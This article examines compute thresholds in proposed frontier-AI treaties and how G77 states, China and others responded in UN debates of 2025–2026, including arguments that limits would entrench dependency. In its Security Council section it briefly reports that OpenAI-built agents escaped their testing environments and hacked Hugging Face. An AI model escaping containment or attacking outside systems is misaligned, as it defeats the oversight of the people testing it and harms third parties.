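# Compute limits on frontier AI and the states far from the frontier

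## Compute thresholds and the states far from the frontier

A compute threshold is the amount of computation used to train an AI model above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act contains one, a 2023 US executive order (since revoked) contained another, and most proposals for an international agreement on advanced AI use one too. Very few developers work near these thresholds, and almost all of them are in the United States or China. Most governments would therefore be signing a treaty about something nobody in their country can do. A state is "far from the frontier" if it has no developer able to train a frontier model (one of the most capable models in existence at the time) now or within the first years of a treaty.

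The dispute is over what these states would lose under such a treaty. A ban on training runs that a state cannot afford does not restrict it today. But treaties often outlast the conditions in which states sign them. A threshold set while two countries hold most of the hardware could still apply when others are ready to exceed it, as could the inspection and chip rules that those two countries designed. Supporters of limits answer that the threshold can be changed, that a dangerous model threatens people far from the laboratory that trained it, and that a poor country gains more from using AI than from building the largest systems. Few governments have explicitly criticized compute thresholds, so much of the objection comes from commentators or is inferred. For instance, when the columnist Imran Khalid warned in the Mail & Guardian of a "rigid, permanent hierarchy", he was referring to the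 concentration of hardware and rule-making in the North and did not mention training limits.

### What a threshold measures

Training a model takes an enormous number of additions and multiplications, which process the training data and adjust the model's internal values. Training compute is the total number of these operations, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). One FLOP is a single calculation on numbers with a decimal point. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2023, has a theoretical peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At 40 per cent of that speed, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 290 days on 1,000 H100s, or a month on 10,000.

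*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, notes that researchers disagree over whether a compute threshold should count only the computation used in the main training run or also the computation used later to refine and run the model.

Regulators care about what a model can do, but nobody can test that before the model exists. The developer knows its compute budget beforehand, and models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, a regularity researchers call scaling laws. Compute is also easier to police than the other ingredients of AI. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that anyone can copy data, algorithms and finished models, whereas chips are physical objects. A large cluster of chips uses a lot of power and is hard to hide,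 suppliers can refuse to sell chips, and inspectors can count them. The supply chain is also narrow. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), a single company holds 80 per cent or more of the world market at several steps. These companies include ASML for the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC for making leading-edge chips and Nvidia for designing AI chips.

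Compute is a rough proxy for what a model can do. Scaling laws are observed regularities that could weaken. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute, so the models that fall below a fixed threshold become more capable each year. A small specialised model may also be dangerous despite using very little compute. For these reasons, most advocates treat the threshold as what Scholefield and colleagues, borrowing a phrase, call an "initial filter", which picks out the models that deserve a closer look. The obvious alternative is a capability threshold, which is based directly on what a model can do. However, it depends on tests that are still immature, and the UK's AI Security Institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

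### Notification, licence and cap

Thresholds differ most in what happens to a developer who crosses them. Under a notification threshold, the developer must tell an authority but may continue training. The US executive order set a threshold of this kind at 10²⁶ FLOP. The EU AI Act also requires notification, above 10²⁵ FLOP, but it adds further duties because it treats general-purpose models above that threshold as posing "systemic risk".

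A licence threshold requires developers to get permission before they exceed it. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty of this kind. Above the line, auditors would examine the model and the developer's information security and governance, and an international network of AI safety institutes could order a pause if it found the risk unacceptable. A cap, the strictest device, forbids all training above the line. Some drafts combine these devices in tiers, with supervised private development at the bottom, then a band in which only a joint international laboratory may train models, then a ban for everyone. Proposed starting thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference.

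For a state with no large developer, the threshold itself may matter less than how it is enforced. Enforcing any compute threshold requires somebody to know where the chips are and what they are doing. Sastry and colleagues describe several tools for this, including an international registry of AI chips, compulsory reports from cloud companies on their customers' training runs, and hardware limits on how many chips can work together, though they differ widely among themselves on which would be desirable. A registry would cover every owner of the listed chips, including a university in Nairobi whose training runs never come near the threshold. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale AI compute from such controls and list the centralisation of power among the risks of compute governance, but a treaty need not follow their advice.

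The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China with no treaty in place, and an agreement could loosen such restrictions for its members or tighten them for states outside it. Because algorithms improve, almost every proposal provides for revising the threshold. One draft has its parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it, and Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, two researchers on compute policy, think a revision every couple of months may be necessary. Domestic laws assign revision to an official body, which in the EU is the AI Office. A state that joins a treaty of this sort accepts a procedure for setting future thresholds as well as the number in the text, and its vote in that procedure, if it has one, may still matter after the original terms have changed.

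### The Group of 77 and China

Most states far from the frontier negotiate at the UN through the Group of 77, or G77. Seventy-seven developing countries founded it in 1964, at the close of the first UN Conference on Trade and Development, and it has kept the name while growing to more than 130 members. Its members make up about two thirds of the General Assembly and usually agree on a joint text before a negotiation starts, though the group has no large body of AI experts and no common AI policy like the EU's.

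China's place in the Group of 77 is ambiguous. The group lists China as a member, but the Chinese government calls itself a supporter and partner, so joint statements are issued in the name of "the Group of 77 and China". China trains frontier models and would be among the first states that any compute threshold restricted. A joint statement on AI is therefore made on behalf of one state near the threshold and well over a hundred that are far below it. The group also omits some states far from the frontier. Mexico left when it joined the OECD in 1994, and Türkiye and many smaller European states never belonged.

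### The present distribution of AI compute

The most quoted global figures come from the United Nations Panel, a body of independent scientists that the General Assembly set up in 2025. Its July 2026 report put 75 per cent of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters in the United States, 15 per cent in China and 10 per cent in all other countries. These shares match the ones that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives for March 2025. That paper is probably the Panel's source, so the figures are about eighteen months old. They cover only clusters that researchers could find, and they count machines by location, although customers abroad can rent many of them. Model development is similarly concentrated. The Panel counted 59 notable AI models from US institutions in 2025, 35 from China and 13 from everywhere else.

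A second figure, that only 32 countries host AI data centres, comes from researchers at Oxford. Their paper, *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025), examined nine public cloud providers with about 70 per cent of the world market. Among press accounts of the study, The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI* gives 32 countries and ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* gives 33. Both are counts of countries where a large cloud company rents out AI chips. They leave out private clusters and government supercomputers, so "more than 150 countries have no AI compute" overstates the result.

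The same team had published its method and a full table by country a year earlier, in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024). The team counted cloud regions, which are clusters of linked data centres around one city. In October 2023 they found 101 regions that offered GPUs, the type of chip used for most AI work. China had 27, the United States 22, Latin America six and Africa one, in South Africa. Matching the table to the G77's membership gives 19 regions in 11 member states other than China, five of them in Singapore. The newest chip of the time, the H100, was available in eight US regions and one in the Netherlands. Three of the 48 regions with its predecessor, the A100, were in G77 states other than China, two in Singapore and one in India. From these results the team distinguished a "Compute North", whose chips suit training, a "Compute South", whose older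 chips are better suited to running finished models, and "Compute Deserts", which have no public cloud AI compute. The table does not show how many chips each region held. The experts they interviewed thought that US regions had more of any given type, which would make the real gap wider than the count suggests.

Published figures for Africa's share of the world total measure different things. Guy Zibi of the research firm Xalam Analytics estimated in a talk that about 0.2 per cent of AI compute is on the continent, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *African infrastructure boom fails to close global 'compute' gap*. Okonji (2026), covering the same talk in *Despite Infrastructure Growth, Africa Accounts for Less Than 1% of Global Compute*, also reports Zibi's figure of 500 to 600 megawatts for working data-centre capacity of every kind. The Africa Data Centres Association, in a 2026 report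 covered by ITWeb, puts Africa at 0.6 per cent of global data-centre capacity, but the megawatts in the same article (360 in Africa, 5,500 worldwide) would make it more than 6 per cent, so the percentage and the megawatts cannot have been calculated on the same basis. Only Zibi's 0.2 per cent is for AI compute, and it is one analyst's estimate.

Latin America's share of computing capacity is harder to establish. UNDP's *Data in the Clouds, Centers on the Ground* gives the region, with the Caribbean, 4.8 per cent of the world's data centres, but that figure counts buildings, most of which have little to do with AI. Khalid's column gives Latin America and Africa together under 3 per cent of computing capacity, without citing a source. The National's *How emerging economies are changing the AI race* (2026) also gives "less than 3 per cent", but for the high-performance computing of the whole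 Global South excluding China and India. The nearest documented figures are in the World Bank's *Compute*, a chapter of its digital progress report for 2025. In June 2025 middle-income countries other than China and India hosted 3 per cent of the world's 500 fastest listed supercomputers, and only 1 per cent of those machines' combined capacity. Even this is an indirect measure, since most of them serve science and were not designed for AI training.

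The size of training runs also shows how far these states are from the frontier. Developers seldom publish how much compute they used to train their newest models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these models, has estimated about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, which the US company xAI released in July 2025. Later runs may well be larger. On the assumptions used above, 100,000 H100 chips would take nearly five months to do that much computation for Grok 4. The World Bank prices one of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips at $30,000 to $40,000, so 100,000 of them would cost at least $3 billion, excluding buildings and power lines.

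A state without chips can rent them, and the World Bank describes compute as highly tradable across borders. So far the trade has mostly served rich countries. In 2023 high-income countries bought about 84 per cent of US cloud exports, lower-middle-income countries bought 2 per cent, and the share bought by low-income countries rounded to zero.

### India and the Gulf states

Some members of the G77 do not fit this pattern, or will not for long. India subsidises AI infrastructure, according to TechRepublic's *Global Divide*, and its government has made plans with Nvidia to offer cheap chips to local start-ups and universities. The United Arab Emirates had three cloud regions in the 2023 census, none with GPUs. In January 2026 The National, an Emirati newspaper, described the country as positioning itself to be the "deployment hub" for the Middle East, Africa and South Asia through Stargate,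 a data-centre project with OpenAI and other US companies.

These plans give India and the Gulf states different stakes in a treaty from those of countries such as Malawi or Bolivia. Export rules determine whether India and the Gulf states can fill their data centres with chips, and a low threshold could apply to a national champion within a few years. They also stand to gain influence that others in the bloc lack. Lehdonvirta and colleagues argue that a government can more easily enforce rules on AI data centres in its own territory than on those abroad, which suggests that a Gulf state could help administer a threshold as well as be subject to it. Malawi's more immediate concern is whether its universities and firms can rent compute at all, and on what terms.

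## What the Group of 77 asks for in UN debates on AI

Between August 2025 and July 2026 the Group of 77 made at least seven joint statements on AI governance at the UN. In them it asked for finance, technology, training and a larger role in writing the rules, but did not mention compute thresholds. In September 2026 the foreign minister of Pakistan, a member of the group, warned the Security Council that efforts to slow frontier AI could become a way of shutting other countries out.

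### UN agreements on AI in 2024 and 2025

The General Assembly adopted two resolutions on civilian AI in 2024, both without a vote. As recommendations, they commit states politically but not legally. The United States led the drafting of the March resolution. In it, states resolved to promote "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, called on one another to stop using systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law, and encouraged help for developing countries that lack access to the technology. China led the July resolution on capacity-building, the UN's term for help with skills, institutions, infrastructure and finance. States agreed to cooperate more on such help and called for a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment. Neither resolution restricts how large a model anyone may train.

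In September 2024 UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation. They committed to setting up an international scientific panel on AI and starting a global dialogue on how to govern it. They also asked the Secretary-General to suggest voluntary ways to fund capacity-building. The proposed Global Fund on AI is part of that discussion.

Creating the two bodies took another eight months of negotiation, in which Kenya represented the G77. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity and report every year, and their reports must be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The Dialogue is an annual meeting where governments exchange experience, with companies, academics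 and civil society also present. Its co-chairs then write a summary. Neither body can make rules, so a compute threshold would need a separate negotiation.

Iraq spoke for the group when the resolution passed. In the G77's *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025), a title the group gives to all its joint statements, Iraq told other states not to mistake the group's flexibility for a willingness to compromise on its core priorities, the first of which was capacity-building. The group had also wanted a clear outcome for the Dialogue and a strong intergovernmental framework around both bodies. In the G77's statement at the Dialogue's launch on 25 September 2025, Iraq added the more ambitious hope that the Panel's impartial advice would help developing countries foster "technological autonomy".

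### Requests made in early 2026

Uruguay spoke for the group in the 2026 preparatory meetings, where the group asked for more than access to finished products. In its statement of 13 January, the group asked for governance frameworks that would let developing countries "establish and scale their own AI capabilities". On 8 May, Uruguay said on the group's behalf that these countries "must not remain mere consumers of AI technologies". It called for better access, on affordable and non-discriminatory terms, to data, computing resources and "foundational models", the large general-purpose models on which developers build other products.

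The group did not specify what its members' own capabilities would consist of. A ministry that adapts a published foreign model to a local language is building a capability, and so is a company that trains a frontier model from scratch. A high cap would prohibit the company's training run but not the ministry's work. The statements therefore conflict with a cap only if the group wants its members to reach the frontier, rather than mainly to adapt and run models.

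The G77 was more specific about the terms of the help it wanted. In January it asked for finance, capacity-building and technology transfer "in particular from developed to developing countries". This wording puts the main obligation on the United States, Europe and other rich states. China classes itself as a developing country, so the wording leaves it free to help as it chooses. In its statement of 13 May 2026, the group asked for technology transfer on "concessional and preferential terms", meaning better terms than the market offers.

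Many of the requests were about whether small countries can take part at all. Speaking for the G77 on 8 April 2026, Uruguay asked for progress on the travel support provided for in resolution 79/325 and asked whether there would be interpretation. It also urged the co-chairs not to hold sessions at the same time, because many G77 delegations are relatively small. In May the group asked for a stronger role in setting technical standards. These practical points would also matter when a treaty's members met to revise a compute threshold, because a delegation with a full vote would still find it hard to influence the result if it could not cover two rooms during a two-day conference.

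The group also wanted the Dialogue to discuss the energy and water that data centres use and the critical minerals in their equipment, which often come from the Global South. It was concerned that developing countries would bear a disproportionate share of the environmental harm from systems built elsewhere.

### The Geneva Dialogue of July 2026

El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, a news item from CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy.

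Before the Global Dialogue, the UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Its press release, published by EIN Presswire as *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), reported that governments were the only group of respondents to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. This fits the G77's priorities, but the result covers governments in general and doesn't measure opinion within the bloc.

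In the G77's statement of 6–7 July 2026, Uruguay told the meeting that AI is "first and foremost, a development issue" for the group. The technology could improve health care, schools, farming and public administration, it said, but only if developing countries had the infrastructure, skills, finance and policy space to take part. Policy space is a state's freedom to choose its own development policies under international rules. Uruguay then proposed four areas of work:

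- **Capacity-building:** a permanent programme that strengthens universities, research centres, regulators and public administrations, where past efforts have often been isolated training courses. Technology transfer and fair access to data and digital infrastructure would be part of it.
- **Finance:** putting into practice the voluntary financing options in the Secretary-General's report.
- **The Dialogue itself:** a forum that also arranges partnerships and technical cooperation and gives countries better access to UN expertise.
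- **Coordination:** closer links between the Panel, the Dialogue and the rest of the UN system, so that scientific evidence leads to practical support.

These requests are modest. The finance would be voluntary, and states could agree to all four areas with or without a limit on frontier training. A government that wanted the G77's support for such a limit could offer to meet these requests, but the group did not present them as conditions for accepting one.

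Uruguay combined these requests with a defence of national control. It called the UN the most legitimate forum for cooperation on AI and asked for "full respect for national sovereignty, national circumstances, development priorities and policy space". Developing countries have long used the idea of policy space in trade negotiations to defend tariffs and subsidies against uniform rules. The same idea would support an objection to any compute rule that prevented a government from building a domestic AI industry. Enforcement raises a more immediate concern about sovereignty, because foreign inspection of a national data centre would affect a state's control over its own territory even if every training run there stayed far below the threshold.

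China used similar language at the same meeting for a narrower idea. In a speech summarized in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on "Bridging AI Divides"* (2026), China's ambassador defined digital sovereignty as the right to choose AI products without pressure to take sides. A country could have that right while importing every AI product it used. Uruguay, speaking for a group that includes China, wanted more than a choice of suppliers. It predicted that the next divide would increasingly be about "access to the capacity to shape technology", meaning the ability to develop, govern and adapt it.

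Uruguay said that the Scientific Panel's preliminary report, published the week before, confirmed many concerns that developing countries had raised throughout the process. It pointed to the Panel's findings that computing infrastructure, data, models and expertise are highly concentrated, and that access to AI and the capacity to govern it are unevenly distributed. It said that without sustained investment, AI could reinforce existing inequalities.

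According to the UN's press release, the Panel had also warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. Uruguay did not mention this warning. It recognised the importance of safe and trustworthy AI in a single paragraph, and said such principles must come with "concrete support" so that all countries can implement them. The group had a new scientific report that dealt with both concentration and safety, and it chose to focus on concentration. This choice is better evidence of its priorities than the absence of any particular policy from its statement.

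The co-chairs' summary has a similar emphasis. According to CADE, the co-chairs recorded calls for more investment in computing power, data, skills and institutions. They stressed the need to go beyond access to AI and build the capacity to develop, shape and govern it, particularly in developing countries. Such summaries are the co-chairs' own accounts, and governments do not negotiate the wording. The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027.

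### The absence of compute limits from the G77's statements

None of the seven statements mentions a compute threshold, a training licence or a cap. The group's record also includes its foreign ministers' annual declarations and its delegations' speeches in many other UN meetings. But the seven statements cover the creation of the Panel and the Dialogue, as well as the first Dialogue itself, where the subject could easily have come up.

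The statement of 8 May comes closest to addressing a compute cap. In it, Uruguay said that measures which restrict "technology flows", or unduly constrain access to knowledge, innovation and finance, risk widening the AI divide and "must be carefully examined". A cap could count as such a measure. Export controls on chips are a more obvious example, because they already exist and directly restrict who can buy the technology. In April the group also asked the Dialogue to consider the effects of "unilateral coercive measures", a UN term for sanctions that states impose without the Security Council's authority. A compute threshold set by treaty would not be unilateral for the states that joined the treaty.

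On 13 May the group said that there is "no one-size-fits-all model for AI governance" and opposed standards that many countries may lack the capacity to implement. This is a stronger argument against administering a threshold than against the threshold itself. A state where nobody trains large models would comply with a cap without having to do anything. But it would need trained officials to keep a register of chips or check reports from cloud companies.

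Other passages could support binding rules. The group said on 8 May that "voluntary approaches alone are insufficient to address systemic risks" and that AI must be developed in a "verifiable" manner. Uruguay was talking about biased algorithms, surveillance and manipulation, which suggests that the first statement was not an endorsement of controls on frontier training, even though the EU AI Act also uses the term "systemic risk". A few days later the group asked for stronger accountability for private companies and linked this to the growing concentration of AI capabilities in a few countries and corporations. It did not say whether accountability should begin before a company trains a model or after it releases one.

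There are several plausible reasons for the silence. The Dialogue does not negotiate rules, so delegations had no draft threshold to accept or reject. A joint statement must also suit members with very different stakes in a threshold, from China to Malawi, and if they disagreed about limits, the easiest solution would be to leave the subject out. The subject may also rank low for governments whose universities cannot get enough computing power for ordinary research.

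The silence does not show which of these explanations is right, and it is not evidence that the group would accept a limit or that the Global South has rejected compute caps. The statements are more useful as a guide to how the group might negotiate. Its requests for finance, technology and participation hardly changed between August 2025 and July 2026, even though a different country was speaking for it, so it would probably make them in talks on a threshold too.

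### The Security Council briefing of 23 September 2026

France called the Security Council briefing while it held the Council's presidency. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an analysis by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes the briefing as the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The Council had discussed AI more generally in each of the three previous years. The subject was more urgent by September 2026 because in July AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

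The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, a co-founder of Hugging Face and Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN Panel, addressed the Council. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better verification and international reporting of serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Bengio named catastrophic misuse, loss of control and concentration of power as three major threats, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Concentration is also the G77's main complaint, which gives safety advocates and developing states some common ground. But a limit that left the existing leaders in place could preserve the concentration that both dislike.

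The United States rejected international control of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that his government "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control for superintelligence", the word the administration now prefers to AI (MeriTalk, *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*). He added that rapid progress was no reason to pause development or "constrain it with new global governance structures" (dpa-AFX, *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*). An internationally agreed compute threshold would be such a constraint. Kratsios had already rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" at the UN Security Council a year earlier (Arms Control Association, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*).

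*AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, in The Business Times, quotes Kratsios as saying that international bodies should concentrate on sharing best practices "to build domestic capacity". The G77 also asks for capacity-building, but it wants finance and technology as well as advice. MeriTalk quotes Kratsios describing a future of "sovereign nations that adopt superintelligence" and "responsible companies that build it". Most of the companies at the frontier are American, so in practice many nations would be adopting what US companies had built. The G77 had already objected to this kind of role in May, when it said that developing countries must not remain mere consumers.

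**China** presented itself as the advocate for developing countries. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, accused "certain major Powers" of pursuing "digital hegemony" through monopoly and said AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people, dpa-AFX reported. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the speech (2026), he also asked for a stronger voice for developing countries and said every country has the right to choose its own AI technologies, products and services. He encouraged open-source development and invited more states to join the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body in Shanghai that China initiated. On safety, he called for better regulatory frameworks, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and he wanted humans to keep the final decision in military uses.

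The New York University analysis places the United States and China in opposite positions, which is accurate on the UN's role. They were closer on training limits. Kratsios ruled them out, and the measures that news agencies attributed to Fu did not include one. China's defence of free choice and open technology also serves its own companies, which compete with American ones for customers in developing countries. G77 members may welcome the extra choice and lower prices, but their interest in a threshold still differs from that of a state whose developers it would restrict.

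### Pakistan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo

Several G77 members held elected seats on the Council at the time, including Pakistan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, spoke about attempts to slow AI development, which people in the industry had also begun to call for. He cautioned that efforts to control the pace of frontier AI should not become a new form of gatekeeping. If a few actors set the pace while restrictions held others back, he said, existing divides would worsen and a safety agenda could become a strategy of technological exclusion. Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) gives the fullest account of his remarks.

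Geo News paraphrased this passage, so Dar may have phrased it differently. *Pakistan warns against AI-driven inequality* (2026), a national news agency's report carried by The Express Tribune, leaves out the condition at the start, so Dar appears to predict exclusion as a certainty. The longer version is more consistent with the rest of his speech. He wanted humans to remain in control of limiting the speed and nature of AI's future capabilities, and he welcomed the recognition that competition was driving a race no one could win safely. He objected to a small group deciding alone. Decisions about risks that everyone bears "cannot rest with a handful of companies or capitals", he said, and he asked for UN forums in which every state could take part.

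Pakistan's statement was the clearest warning from a developing state at the briefing. Dar did not mention compute, but his argument can be applied to limits on it. He would have grounds to oppose a threshold that Washington and Beijing set between themselves and enforced by withholding chips from everyone else, but much less reason to oppose one that all states had helped to set and that left access to chips open below the threshold.

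The underlying complaint was older than the debate about pace. In the Council's debate of September 2025, Pakistan's defence minister said that AI must not become "a tool of coercion, or technological monopoly", according to Dawn's *Pakistan calls for AI to be regulated under UN charter*. Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism" at the same meeting, as reported in CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. A year later, Dar added the suggestion that safety measures themselves might become a means of exclusion.

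Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the Congolese foreign minister, told the Council that developing countries "cannot be reduced to the role of mere users" of technologies designed elsewhere, and should not merely receive standards they had too little part in shaping. Her remarks appear in *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*, a Reuters report on that week's meetings published in The Straits Times. In the General Assembly, where 128 delegations raised AI, the prime minister of Belize warned that poor governance could leave developing countries dependent on technologies and rules designed elsewhere. Reuters also found that leaders from the Global South wanted coordinated global action on AI, in sharp contrast to the United States. Their complaint about foreign rules was therefore an argument for taking part in international regulation, not for opposing it.

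Pakistan returned to the subject in November 2026, at a Council debate on technology and conflict. Its representative, Syed Haider Shah, said that measures taken in the name of technological security must not be used to block other countries' access to technology and infrastructure. He also defended every state's right to use technology for peaceful purposes, according to a Turkish news report, *Pakistan BM Daimi Temsilcisi Shah, nükleer komutada yapay zeka kullanımına karşı çıktı*. Fu, speaking for China at the same debate, also defended the right to peaceful use and warned against technological barriers and stretching the idea of national security too far, the Arabic-language site Elbalad News reported.

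The claim to peaceful use has a precedent in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises its members' right to civilian nuclear energy while forbidding most of them nuclear weapons. Pakistan has never joined that treaty and has nuclear weapons. The line between permitted and forbidden uses would be harder to draw for AI, because the same chips can train a frontier model or run a hospital's software. Shah's reference to infrastructure makes this a practical problem for any compute agreement, since a supplier that withholds chips to prevent a large training run also withholds them from hospitals.

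## The charge that compute limits would make dependency permanent

Dependency means reliance on foreign models, chips or cloud services that a state can neither replace nor influence. Most of the world already depends on the United States and China. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, all fifty top-ranked foundation models come from those two countries. Critics of compute limits charge that a limit would make this dependency permanent, so showing that it exists is not enough. No single critic seems to have published the whole argument, but its parts fit together well.

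### The argument at full strength

The leading developers grew without any international limit on training. They chose the size of their models, sold access to them and spent the income on larger ones. A treaty signed now would leave them with the engineers, data centres and customers they gained in those years, and these advantages reinforce one another. *Silicon Borders* (2025), a Cairo Review essay on global justice and AI infrastructure, describes the cycle. A company with many users collects data that improves its models, and its current models help to train their successors, while a company that starts later has neither the users nor the models.

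A cap would also add a legal barrier for latecomers, whose main barrier today is money. A Brazilian or Nigerian developer that cannot afford to train a frontier model can still hope for investors or cheaper chips, and newcomers do sometimes catch up. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that matched earlier ones from OpenAI. Under a cap, a developer that finally had the money would still need the treaty's members to change the rule.

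A universal cap would hold the leaders to the same limit as everyone else. This answers the charge well for a cap but less well for a licence, because a licence favours whoever can meet its requirements. According to an article from United Nations University, AI rules in general can have this effect, because strict regulations require legal, technical and institutional resources that many developing countries lack. They can therefore act as trade barriers that keep out firms whose products are safe.

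Latecomers barred from building the strongest models would have to rent them, and the supplier could cut them off. The Cairo Review essay calls this the most effective form of control in US policy, because a company can close an online account at any time but nobody can recall an exported chip. Companies also tend to block more customers than the law requires. According to *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (2026), an essay in The Express Tribune, the US Commerce Department briefly barred foreign nationals from two frontier AI systems that universities and companies were already using, and restored access at the end of June 2026.

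The leaders would probably also have the most influence over later versions of the rule. A fixed threshold covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028 there will be 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶, which could strain the authorities monitoring them. Somebody would have to revise the threshold, and many of the people who understand large training runs work for the companies that run them. A revision body that relied on their advice could raise the threshold when those companies were ready to train larger models and leave it unchanged when a newcomer approached it. This is a prediction, since no such body exists, but it fits a pattern that Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, see in current AI rule-making, where the states and companies with the most resources "cement their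 dominance over governance structures".

Meanwhile, money and data would keep flowing to the leaders. *AI and the Global South* (Danish, 2026) warns that developing countries could be "locked into a dependent role" as a source of data and cheap labour while the financial returns go elsewhere. Much of this labour is data labelling, in which workers tag text and images, some of them graphic, for models to learn from. Many labellers are freelancers with low pay and no job security. Their work improves foreign models that their countries then pay to use, and those payments help fund the next generation of models.

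Most of this cycle already operates without any limit on compute. Danish blames weak policy for the risk and does not mention a compute limit. A limit would add a legal prohibition and a body with the power to change it. These would make dependency permanent only if some of these states would otherwise have reached the frontier and the treaty's members then refused to let them reach it.

The evidence on whether they would get there is mixed. Danish thinks most countries will find the investment hard to afford or justify. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023), a paper on the Global South and catastrophic AI risk, argues that some Global South countries are potential locations for training highly capable AI. But a foreign developer could do the training, in which case the host would gain a data centre but not much independence.

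### The critics and their targets

The South Centre, a research organisation that belongs to developing countries, comes closest to describing dependency as permanent. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) warned that these countries risk "entrenching dependence" on external AI, including systems trained on their own national data. Like the G77 at the same meeting, the South Centre called AI a development issue first. It wanted governments to treat training data as a sovereign resource, make technology transfer mandatory and promote open-source AI so that no country is tied to one supplier. It also asked that developing countries help to set safety approaches and evaluation frameworks, which assumes that such approaches and frameworks will exist. The statement does not mention compute thresholds.

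Two civil-society coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum (45 member organisations) and the Global South Alliance (26), make the part of the argument about money and data. CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026) summarises their joint statement to the July Dialogue, in which they blame the current path of AI for consolidating "neocolonial structures of development". The coalitions support some limits themselves. They want a worldwide moratorium on the sale and use of systems that threaten human rights, such as social scoring, spyware and autonomous weapons, and a binding UN treaty on transnational companies.

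These are limits on use, and they don't address how large a model anyone may train. The coalitions also propose a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, which would give researchers from developing countries access to shared public compute. A treaty that reserved the largest training runs for a joint international laboratory might come close to this idea if those researchers could use the laboratory in practice.

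The Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), a written submission from May, asks states to recognise "common but differentiated responsibilities" as a basic norm of AI governance. Under this principle, which comes from environmental law, all states share responsibility for a problem, but those that did more to cause it and have more means to solve it take on heavier duties. For training compute, this would suggest a strict limit on the leaders and a looser one, or none, on latecomers. Supporters of a cap would object that a dangerous model is just as dangerous when a poorer country trains it. Exempting a small emitter from climate policy does little harm, but exempting a single developer from a compute cap could in principle defeat the purpose of the treaty.

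Scholars of the "Global Majority" focus on who writes the rules. Okolo and Raji use the term for countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have experienced social and economic marginalisation. They point to US and Chinese companies whose products become standards by default, and to the "Brussels Effect", the tendency of EU regulation to spread abroad. A compute threshold could spread the same way, since the EU already has one and a government without its own experts might copy it.

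In *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, Cai and Guan (2026) also link dependence to the concentration of capital and models and to rules that spill over from abroad. They add that Pacific and Caribbean island states are in a very different position from larger countries in the Global South.

These critics all attack market concentration and unequal rule-making. Published attempts to apply their argument to a compute threshold or a pause in frontier training are very hard to find. Among governments, Pakistan came closest when its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, warned the Security Council about gatekeeping in September 2026. Outside government, the closest is the United Nations University article on trade barriers, but it discusses safety regulation in general.

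At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said that restricting AI's development would "unfairly benefit incumbents". *The AI Race*, a South Centre research paper (Uribe Terán, 2025), quotes the remark as a sign of Washington's preference for deregulation. Vance represented the country where most of the incumbents are and was arguing for fewer rules, while critics from the digital-justice movement usually want more. Bot Populi's *AI regulation talk*, for example, calls the recent retreat from AI regulation dangerous for democracy.

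### The ladder argument

The charge resembles an older complaint about trade. In 1841 the German economist Friedrich List wrote that Britain had grown strong behind tariffs and shipping restrictions and was now recommending free trade to everyone else. He compared this to climbing to the top and then kicking away the ladder.

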